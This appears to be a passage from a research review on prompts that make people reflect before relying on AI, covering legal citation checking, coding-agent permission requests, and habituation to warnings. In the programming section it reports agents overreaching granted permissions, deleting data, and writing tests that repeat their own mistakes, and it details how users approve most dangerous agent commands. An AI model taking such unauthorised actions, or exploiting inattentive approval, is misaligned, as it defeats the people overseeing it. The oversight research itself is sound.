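Liu and colleagues tested how much of both jobs AI could do. They collected 1,000 excerpts from old appeal briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided, most of them wrong. AI agents then looked for the errors by searching legal databases and the web. GPT-5 found the most errors:

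| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | 95% |
| The case does not say what the brief claims | 83% |

GPT-5 also found most of the misstated cases, so software can sometimes check whether a case supports a claim as well as whether it exists. But in these examples, either the researchers had changed a statement's meaning or an AI model had misdescribed a case's main ruling. Both kinds of error are probably easier to judge than whether a real precedent applies to a new set of facts.

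False alarms are the bigger problem. About six in ten of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained no error, and the proportion would presumably be higher in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer. Some false alarms came from checking whether citations exist, because free databases are incomplete. Among 132 genuine citations missing from the main free database, GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter and a weaker model flagged two-thirds. Claude Code, running a newer model, was correct on 76% of the passages it flagged but found only 63% of the errors.

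A lawyer could honestly sign a certificate that reads "I have checked the citations" after only looking up the case names, because the wording doesn't separate checking that a case exists from checking that it supports her claim. An interface could instead check that the cases exist, then ask her to mark the passage in each one that supports her claim. She would have to open the case to do that, unless she asked an AI to find the passage, which would defeat the purpose. Research on making checking easier suggests this is a promising direction, but the design still needs a trial.

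### Experiments with law students

The early experiments tested whether AI helps with legal work, not how to stop people from relying on it too much. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial, found that students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a trial first released in 2025, then tested two newer tools on 127 students. OpenAI's o1-preview reasons before answering, and Vincent AI bases its answers on legal sources that users can check. Both tools improved the overall quality of work on four of six assignments, but the evidence that they improved accuracy was mixed. LawNext (2025) reports that the students' work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent AI. The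 number with Vincent AI was about the same as with no AI.

If the assignments were spread evenly, each tool was used for about 250 of them. That works out to roughly one hallucination per 23 assignments with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent AI. The difference is encouraging for tools with source links, but the links may not be the reason, because the two tools also used different models and ways of prompting. Links also don't make an answer reliable by themselves. Magesh and Surani found in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that commercial legal research tools of this kind still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

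The best evidence on showing users the source comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). When a creditor sues over a debt and the defendant doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default if the paperwork meets certain requirements. In Los Angeles, court staff spend about four minutes checking each case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

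Sixty-six law students learned to do these checks, then half did them with an AI assistant and half did them alone. For each requirement, the assistant gave a verdict, an explanation and quotations that the student could view in the original document. Across the seven requirements, average accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the AI alone and 94% for students with the AI. Students with the AI were also 26% faster. They sometimes accepted the AI's mistakes but caught most of them. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people with AI advice did much worse than the AI alone.

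The gain on serious defects is less certain because there were few to find. Students with the AI caught 9 of the 11 defects that should have led to rejection, and students without it caught 8. Students with the AI did much better at spotting creditors who asked for more than they had originally claimed, catching 17 of 18 compared with 11 of 18. No group saw the AI's verdicts without the quotations, so the trial can't show how much the quotations helped.

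*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of AI help for 206 law students reading legal complaints. Highlighting the original text cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. One-sentence summaries had no effect, and adding them to the highlighting made it less useful. Highlighting may have worked better because it keeps people reading the source. The experiment didn't test whether students would notice wrong highlights.

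A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota complicates the case for making lawyers answer before they consult AI. About 100 students summarised an unfamiliar area of law, half of them with AI. All then wrote a second memo without AI, and those who had used it earlier did better. The students then had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with AI, and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that many of the memos got slightly worse. The students already had a complete answer of their own to compare with the AI's suggestions, which is what answer-first designs try to achieve. But the short deadline may have caused the decline, and no group revised without AI for comparison.

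### Judges and risk scores

Some American judges see a computer-generated score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allows such scores only with written warnings about their limitations, which are an official reflection intervention. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying who would reoffend. Plainer wording or information about the scores' low accuracy made essentially no difference.

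Real judges may not need much warning about relying on risk scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes a field trial of 1,891 cases in which judges received a risk score for some decisions but not others. Judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time, but this overstates its influence because they would have reached many of the same decisions anyway. Their error rates were no different with the score than without it. The review finds little sign of overreliance, and one study suggests that judges paid less attention to the scores over time.

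It is less clear whether deciding first protects people from a bad score. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, reports an experiment in which lay participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving the machine's advice. This is consistent with people sticking to a judgment once they have made it. But the 7% is a share of all cases, including those in which the machine agreed with them, and a low rate of change is only useful if people resist wrong advice more than right advice.

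## Can reflection interventions prevent errors in AI-assisted programming?

No published experiment appears to show that a reflection intervention helps programmers catch errors in AI-written code. There is more evidence about permission requests, but it is discouraging. People approve nearly all of them, and in one large experiment they approved most of the dangerous ones too.

Programmers rely on AI when they accept its code and when they approve actions it wants to take. Approval matters more now that many programmers use coding agents, AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude Code that edit files and run commands on the programmer's computer. An agent may ask permission before installing a package or deleting a folder. Reviewing the finished code is not enough to catch a harmful action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a command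 can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code.

### What tests catch and what they miss

Unlike a doctor choosing a treatment, a programmer can try out AI-generated code before relying on it. Automated tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They catch the same errors regardless of how alert the programmer is, so they can replace some of the checking that a reflection intervention tries to encourage.

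But tests only catch errors that somebody thought to test for. Suppose an AI writes the part of an online shop that applies discount codes. The tests try a 10% code and a 25% code, and both prices come out right. A 150% code would make the shop pay the customer, but no test tries one. Tests miss many security holes in the same way, because attackers look for inputs that nobody expected.

Tests can also repeat a misunderstanding. Suppose the shop wants to offer free delivery on orders over $50 after discounts, but the AI interprets this as $50 before discounts. If the AI also writes the tests, they will contain the same mistake and the code will pass. Ordinary tests also don't show whether the code is needlessly complicated, or whether the agent deleted something important while writing it.

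Developers report many of these problems. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 users of coding agents, 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction. The same share had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. Only 38% said they rely on automated tests when they review an agent's code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. So people still need to judge the code after it passes the tests, and doing so is difficult.

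### Making students work through the code

In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested seven ways of making students think about AI-written code before they could use it. Some students had to put scrambled lines in order, and others had to find errors the AI had planted. In one design, students explained what each step should do before they saw its code. In another, they traced the code and predicted the values of its variables.

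The first experiment had 82 computer science students, with 10 or 11 using each design. A control group saw only the code with an explanation. After four practice problems, everyone solved two similar problems without AI. The researchers then revised the two most promising designs and tested them on 42 other students, each of whom used both designs and the ordinary one.

| Design | First experiment: score without AI | Second experiment: score without AI | Second experiment: time with the AI's code |
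|---|---|---|---|
| Code and explanation shown at once | 32 | 58 | 8 minutes |
| Explain each step before seeing it | 58 | 55 | 14 minutes |
| Trace the code and predict values | 54 | 64 | 21 minutes |

None of the differences in scores was statistically significant. In the first experiment, students who explained each step scored 27 points higher than the control group, but the p-value was 0.058, and the correction for seven comparisons required a value below 0.007. In the second experiment, the lead disappeared. Part of the original lead was probably luck, since the highest-scoring of seven small groups is likely to have benefited from chance. The experiments also differed. The second had harder practice questions and a final test in which students filled in missing lines instead of writing whole programs.

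Kazemitabaar and colleagues recommend explaining each step because it seemed to help students judge their own ability. Students' confidence correlated with their later scores at 0.26 with this design (p = 0.017), compared with 0.16 for the ordinary design. This is weak evidence because the researchers didn't test whether the two correlations differed, and the p-value seems to count each student's two test problems as if they came from different people. With 42 independent results, a correlation of 0.26 would have a p-value of about 0.10.

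The AI's code was correct except where the researchers had it insert errors for students to find, so the experiments measured learning rather than overreliance. The version with inserted errors comes closest to real code review, but students found it significantly more frustrating than the ordinary version, and several said the errors confused them.

The extra steps may also have discouraged students from running their code, which is a useful habit. In the first experiment, students with the ordinary design ran the finished code 3.9 times on average, while those who traced it ran it 0.6 times. The researchers suggest that students who had traced the code already knew what it would do. Skipping a test run is harmless when the code is correct, but a professional who skips one because she has just answered questions about the code could miss an error. Kazemitabaar and colleagues sensibly propose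 that future tools run the tests first and question the user only if the code passes.

### Keeping the ability to find errors

An interface can make a programmer look at code for longer, but that won't help if she doesn't understand it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether using AI stops people from gaining that understanding. They did the research at Anthropic, where Shen was on a fellowship. Their 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance developers, had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, capable of writing the whole solution.

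Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, about the library. Those who had used AI for the tasks scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster (p = 0.39). The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

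Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the AI. Four participants who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. Four who kept asking it to fix or check their code had the lowest average, 24%.

This evidence is too weak to conclude that an interface should make everyone ask questions. The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the curious or capable ones may have asked more questions and would have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't measure what happens over months of work. When Kazemitabaar and colleagues made students engage with the code, they found no reliable gain in learning. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that nobody has yet shown AI eroding skills across the population.

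Few studies have tested reflection interventions in professional code review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the closest, an eye-tracking study of labels that attribute code to a language model. Developers looked longer at the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

### More code than people can review

Any step that makes reviewers think takes time, and AI has left them with less of it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main code.

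| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. These figures imply that reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests but still fell behind. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so their number grew roughly ninefold.

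Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It may mean the AI reviewers caught what the humans would have caught, or that hurried human reviews had never caught much. But a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. He and his colleagues warn that the measure misses defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain.

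Designers who required a reflection step on every pull request would add work for reviewers who already approve many of them without comment. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write. Requiring the step only for a few risky changes, such as those that affect payments or passwords, would be easier to sustain, although no study here has tested this.

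### How people answer permission requests

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%.

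A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests. Measuring overreliance requires knowing which requests people should have refused.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so the overreliance rate was 86%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

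The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they probably took less care than they would at work. The experiment also supported Anthropic's plan to replace most permission requests with an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, so its underreliance is unknown.

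The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. If both had judged every command and either could block it, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human review added almost nothing in this experiment, although real users know things about their projects that the testers could not.

Experienced users supervise an agent differently from new users. jc-aiwiki, summarising an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a better use of attention, though users can't step in quickly enough to stop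 a deletion that takes half a second.

Programmers who carefully review an AI agent's code aren't necessarily careful about which actions they let it take. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other respondents, which is not a significant difference. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Respondents who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much respondents used agents.

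Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Their results suggest that people save their attention for certain requests. About 77% of those who answered said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said they are more careful when a request is unexpected. One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

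### Fewer and better-placed questions

If attention is limited, asking less often could catch more. Let $s$ be the share of dangerous actions that still lead to a question when the software asks less often. Let $h_{\text{few}}$ and $h_{\text{many}}$ be the shares of dangerous requests that users refuse when they see few or many questions. Asking less often protects users more when

$$s \times h_{\text{few}} > h_{\text{many}}$$

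Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and a dangerous one comes near the end. If the software asks the user to approve every action, Anthropic's figures suggest that she has about a 5% chance of refusing the dangerous one. Now suppose it asks about only ten actions, with a 90% chance that the dangerous one is among them. If she stays as alert as people were early in a session, when they refused 17% of dangerous actions, her chance of stopping it is 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. At these refusal rates, the software could miss up to 70% of dangerous actions before asking less often became worse than asking every time. But if the dangerous action comes at the start, when the user is still alert, asking less often brings no gain.

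Better placement could also raise the 17% if, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, people weigh the benefit of a check against the effort it takes. When the software drops 90 harmless requests out of 100 and keeps the only dangerous one, each remaining check is ten times as likely to find the danger. People also respond less to repeated warnings, so asking fewer questions may make each one more noticeable.

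In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks users for permission less often and in clearer terms. Many agents offer a choice between allowing a tool once and always allowing it. If a user always allows a file-search tool so that the agent can look through her sales folder, she may also have let it search the rest of her computer. This system offers permissions with limits, such as "only this folder", and asks again when the agent tries to go beyond them. Users can also state fixed rules in ordinary language, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else.

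Sixteen people tried both the new permission system and the ordinary one. Beforehand, only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Participants chose a lasting but limited permission in 46.3% of decisions with the new system, compared with a lasting, unlimited permission in 13.3% with the ordinary one. The new system let 41.9% of the agent's actions proceed without asking because earlier permissions covered them, and 15 participants preferred it.

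These results show that people will accept narrower permissions when the choice is easy, but not that they refuse harmful requests more often. Testing that would need an experiment like Anthropic's. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions with 1,435 actions and counted 291 that went beyond what the user had already allowed. A system that asked only about those would still interrupt the user at about one action in five. Their system detected 95.5% of the 291 and Claude Code's automated check stopped 2.1%, but the comparison favours their system because it relies on that system's definition of a boundary. The automated check looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and many of the 291 were probably harmless.

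Another experiment gives a reason not to move all the questions to the beginning. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some had an automated reviewer, and others wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach by the agent than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions later, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

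What an agent asks programmers to review may matter as much as how often it asks. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of that difference must come from plans containing more to disagree with, and users may reject a plan just to ask for a better one. Still, a plan lets programmers check whether the agent has misunderstood the task. Misunderstandings are the problem developers most often step in to correct, and tests can miss them. When Wu and colleagues asked developers where agents should pause, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

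A well-placed question also has to give the user something to check. Wu and colleagues report that developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. This is only a correlation, and careful people may both inspect changes and refuse risky requests. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A request that shows which files a command will delete, and whether they can be recovered, would give them more to check than the command alone.

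## Do people stop noticing prompts that they see again and again?

People usually respond less to a prompt the more often they see it, but the design greatly affects how fast this happens. In a three-week field experiment with security warnings, people at first rejected 87% of risky apps. By the end, they rejected 55% if the warning always looked the same and 76% if its appearance kept changing. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with prompts to think about AI advice.

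### Four reasons why people stop responding

Habituation is when a person responds less to a prompt because they have seen it many times. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard theory, in which people unconsciously compare each warning with their memory of earlier ones and pay less attention if the two match. Some attention should return after a break from the warning, because the memory fades, or when the warning looks different, because it no longer matches the memory.

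Three other problems can look the same in the data, but they have different remedies:

| Problem | Why people respond less | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | They have seen the same prompt many times | A break, or a new appearance |
| Effect decay | Time has passed since the last prompt | Another prompt |
| Fatigue from workload | They have too much to do | Less work |
| A reasonable decision to ignore the prompt | It has usually been wrong | Fewer false alarms |

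Accuracy prompts on social media lose their effect within hours or days, so a platform might want to show them more often. But showing them more often causes habituation, so people stop noticing them.

### Five days in a scanner and three weeks on a phone

Vance and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed in with ordinary software screens. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied, for example by turning red or jiggling when they appeared.

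Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated, and people's eyes stopped at fewer points on the screen (an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth). Within a day, each repetition reduced the number of stops by about 0.31 for the unchanging warnings and 0.20 for the changing ones, so varying the warnings slowed habituation by about a third. Roughly half of each day's decline reversed overnight.

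People who look less at a familiar warning may recognise it and already know what to do, so the second experiment measured what people did. For 15 weekdays, 102 students chose three apps a day from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four alarming permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or record them at any time, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules.

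Participants saw about five warnings a day, a far more realistic number than in the scanner. When the warning stayed the same, the share of risky apps they rejected fell 32 percentage points, from 87% to 55%. When the warning rotated through 16 designs, the share fell 11 points, so varying the design prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

A break from warnings also seemed to help students reject risky apps. The odds of rejecting one were about 2.2 times as high when a student had gone at least a day without a warning. But this result was only just significant on a one-sided test, and a standard two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

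Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings. Vance and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the decline. It doesn't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups, because ignoring the warnings was equally safe in both, and students who ignored them for that reason should have done so whatever colour they were. The gap is therefore good evidence of habituation. The 11-point fall in the group that saw the changing warning could have any of several causes.

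The main analysis covered only the risky apps. The changing warning may have made students reject more of the safe ones too. If so, it worked partly by making them suspicious of everything, as the stern warning does.

### Making people touch the text

Another approach is to keep the warning the same but make people do something before they can dismiss it. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested this with 872 people, who had to answer the same pop-up box as many times as they could in five minutes. At first they could only answer "yes", and a line of text in the box counted their answers. Halfway through, the text changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early.

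| What people had to do before pressing "yes" | Followed the new instruction the first time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% |
| Nothing, but the text was yellow on black | 15% |
| Wait for an animated highlight to reach the text | 59% |
| Wait for the highlight, then for the text to reappear letter by letter | 56% |
| Move the mouse across the text | 58% |
| Wait for the highlight, then move the mouse across the text | 44% |
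| Retype the text | 74% |

About 60% of people with the plain box never followed the instruction, although it would have let them stop working early. They had seen the box many more times than people with the slower designs, but the extra exposure wasn't the reason. A separate group saw the plain box only 22 times before the change, about as often as people with the slower designs, and just 13% of them followed the instruction at once.

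The result for yellow text shows that testing a design only once can be misleading. The same colours that were practically useless after repetition had worked surprisingly well in an earlier experiment, where people saw a software installation warning for the first time.

Everyone in the 2013 experiment had seen the box many times before the text changed, so the results could be used to compare the designs after heavy repetition, but not to measure how much attention to each had fallen. The following year, *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, repeated the experiment and added groups who had seen the box only a few times. For the plain box, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third with more repetition. Some of the designs that delayed people also became less effective, but two that made people interact with the changing text showed no decline.

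This suggests that a step that makes people engage with the content will stay effective longer than a simple delay. The antibiotics trial is consistent with that, because the prompt to write a justification kept working for the 18 months it was in use. But the pop-up experiments were an easy test, because anyone who read the new instruction knew what to do. A doctor can retype an AI's diagnosis word for word and still not see that it is wrong. The pop-up task was also artificial, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest that people annoyed by the slow designs may have been keener to try "no" once it became available.

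Requiring interaction also slows people down. The first time, people took a median of 37 seconds to work out how to move the mouse across the text. With practice they took under five seconds, but the step still added three or four seconds to every answer.

People may also overlook a new prompt because they are used to seeing others like it. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. This can happen even when people know the difference between the two. The carryover was smaller when the warnings looked different or required a different response. Users may therefore fail to notice a prompt in an AI tool the first time they see it if it resembles a cookie notice.

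### Warnings that people still heed

Habituation doesn't make every familiar warning useless. In 2013, the Chrome and Firefox browsers recorded how consenting users responded to 25.4 million security warnings in everyday use. The table shows how often people clicked through and visited the site anyway:

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7% | 23% |
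| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9% | 18% |
| The site's security certificate has a problem | 33% | 70% |

People heeded at least three-quarters of the warnings about harmful software and fake sites. These warnings filled the whole page and were rarely false alarms. Certificate warnings are often false alarms, because a site's owner may have set up the certificate badly.

Chrome users ignored the warning for the most common certificate problem most often (82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates). They also dismissed it faster, typically in 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. Both patterns could reflect habituation or a sensible judgment that the most common warning is the least informative. The browser data doesn't show which warnings were justified, so these percentages don't measure how often people made mistakes.

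Chrome's much higher rate of ignored certificate warnings may be partly due to repetition. Firefox could remember that a user had chosen to trust a site, while Chrome warned her again on every visit. The repeated warnings may have made Chrome users pay less attention. They also inflate the percentage, because a user who trusts one badly configured site and visits it nine times counts as ignoring nine warnings.

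Extra clicks didn't seem to make people think. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a warning about harmful software, and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users got past it more often. People may decide before the first click, and the second click gives them no new information.

### Why clinicians override alerts

Hospital and clinic software has interrupted clinicians with alerts for decades, for example when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. People in medicine call this alert fatigue, whether the cause is habituation, overwork or justified impatience.

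Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these causes using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. If overwork were the cause, clinicians who saw more patients should have followed fewer alerts, but the number of patients made no detectable difference. Habituation should have made clinicians respond less to a newly introduced reminder over the following months, but their response didn't decline.

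The content and number of the alerts mattered more. Clinicians became 30% less likely to follow a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. About a third of all reminders were such repeats. A clinician who has already considered a reminder and decided against it learns nothing from seeing it again. The study was observational, so clinicians who saw many repeats may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that much alert fatigue is a reasonable response to uninformative alerts.

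### What a user learns from 100 alerts

Suppose an alert appears in 100 cases and only 3 of them need action. A conscientious user who stops to check every time will find nothing in 97 cases, and there is about a 51% chance that her first 20 alerts are all false alarms.

Suppose she began by guessing that half of the alerts would matter, and held that guess as loosely as if she had already seen two real alerts and two false ones. A simple Bayesian estimate of the share that matter is then

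$$\frac{2 + \text{real alerts seen}}{4 + \text{all alerts seen}}$$

After 20 false alarms, her estimate of how often the alert is right has fallen from 50% to 2/24, or about 8%. After all 100 cases, it is 5/104, or about 5%. By obeying the alert, she has correctly learned that it is nearly always wrong.

If an alert looks the same in 100 cases and only three need action, the user can't learn from it which three matter. If she checks every case and each check takes a minute, she spends about 33 minutes for every case that needs action. That time is worthwhile if the alert prevents a fatal drug interaction, but not if it only prevents a missing postcode.

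A user can start ignoring an alert for a good reason and never find out when that reason no longer applies. Ignoring the alert has no bad result in 97 of 100 cases. In the other three, the harm may appear months later or affect someone the user never sees again.

Turning this alert red might win back her attention for a while, but she would soon learn that it is still wrong 97% of the time. The lasting fix is to make it more selective. If it appeared in only 20 cases, including the 3 that matter, she would find a real problem about once in every seven checks.

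The same arithmetic applies to an "Are you sure?" prompt that appears whenever a user accepts an AI's answer. If the AI is right 97% of the time, then even if she accepts every answer, 97% of the prompts interrupt her unnecessarily.

### Repeated advice from an AI

People can also tire of the AI's advice itself. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people were asked to make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered each question, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Each question had two good answers and two or three bad ones, and the AI always recommended a good one. Participants were not told whether they had been right.

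One group received advice on every question. The other group saw "No advice available" on two questions that the researchers picked at random from the middle of the session. The researchers had told this group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help.

The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Everyone received advice on the last two questions. On those questions, the 115 self-rated experts switched to the AI's answer 53% of the time if it had sometimes given no advice earlier, compared with 38% if it had always given advice. Other participants switched slightly less often if the AI had sometimes given no advice (68% compared with 73%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

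The researchers then looked at how the experts' behaviour changed during the session, using only questions they had first answered wrongly:

| Self-rated experts | Accepted advice early on | Accepted advice later |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on every question | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Advice sometimes withheld | 60.6% | 67.2% |

The gap between the groups in the later period is fairly clear (p = 0.013). The main evidence that constant advice wears experts down is the decline in the first row, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.082). The analysis was exploratory and covered only 182 answers from a session of about 15 minutes.

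Wolczynski and colleagues seem to overstate their claim that the decline comes from the mental burden of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against one's own. Experts did report less burden when the AI was sometimes silent (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), but the researchers estimate that the lower burden raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, a small part of the 15-point difference on the last two questions.

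Another explanation is that the AI gave experts a reason to doubt it. On two of the middle questions, the group with constant advice saw the AI recommend the second good answer even if they had already chosen the first. An expert who knew her answer was sound could reasonably have concluded that the AI was unreliable. The researchers found no sign that experts who saw the AI disagree with them more often later accepted less of its advice, but with so few experts they could easily have missed such an effect.

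The experts in this experiment relied on the AI too little, whereas reflection interventions try to stop people from relying on it too much. An expert who has tired of weighing the AI's advice might ignore it, as in this experiment, or start accepting it without thinking. In a study by Lebovitz and colleagues, which Wolczynski and colleagues cite, radiologists in two of the three departments found the AI's input so demanding to evaluate that they stopped using it in their judgments. A reflection intervention that adds work to every piece of advice could make experts stop using the AI sooner.

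### The missing long experiment

No published experiment appears to have repeated a reflection intervention for weeks with people who use AI advice. Most of the tests lasted a single session. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* that one-off tests of AI tools are no longer enough, because people's habits and opinions change as they gain experience. They say longer studies are rare because researchers have to keep participants from dropping out and keep the software working throughout.

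The closest evidence comes from other kinds of prompt. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, a four-week study of 31 people, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) used AI to put participants' faces on videos of fitter people doing the same exercises. Those who watched the videos kept performing better than those who didn't, but their improvement slowed after two weeks, and in interviews they described getting used to the videos. By then, some had adopted the fitter version of themselves as a goal, so the early benefit lasted even as the videos lost their novelty. It is unknown whether a question about an AI's answer could create a similar habit.

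People could also get used to prompts in AI tools much faster than the students in the app experiment did. Those students saw about five warnings a day, while a programmer may see dozens of permission requests in an afternoon. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

A good test would give professionals the same AI tool for at least a month, show a prompt to half of them, and plant a few wrong answers in the first and last weeks. If the prompt helped less by the end, researchers could change its appearance for some users and show it only on doubtful answers for others. If changing its appearance restored the benefit, that would suggest habituation. If only showing it less often did so, that would suggest users had noticed how rarely the prompt was worth their time.

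## Is it paternalistic to make users stop and think?

Making users stop and think is paternalistic if they haven't agreed to it and the only aim is to protect them from their own mistakes. Some designs for people who use AI in their private lives fit this description, but few designs for doctors, lawyers and programmers do, because mistakes in those jobs mostly harm other people.

### Three conditions and four designs

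In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin says that someone acts paternalistically towards a person if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he thinks it will be good for her. Roughly, liberty concerns which options she has, and autonomy concerns whether she controls her own decisions.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into one company's shares, and the chatbot's maker worries that she will follow bad advice. The maker could have the chatbot show a question she can dismiss, such as "What would make this advice wrong?" It could delay the advice for 30 seconds, or make her write down a reason before the chatbot buys the shares. Or it could have the chatbot withhold advice and only ask her questions.

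These designs differ most on the first condition. Dworkin writes that a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy, and a question the user can close with one click is much the same. A 30-second delay removes the option of acting at once, which matters little for a decision about savings but could matter a lot in an emergency. Requiring a written reason is a clearer case of interference, because Dworkin lists "imposing requirements or conditions" among the obvious interferences.

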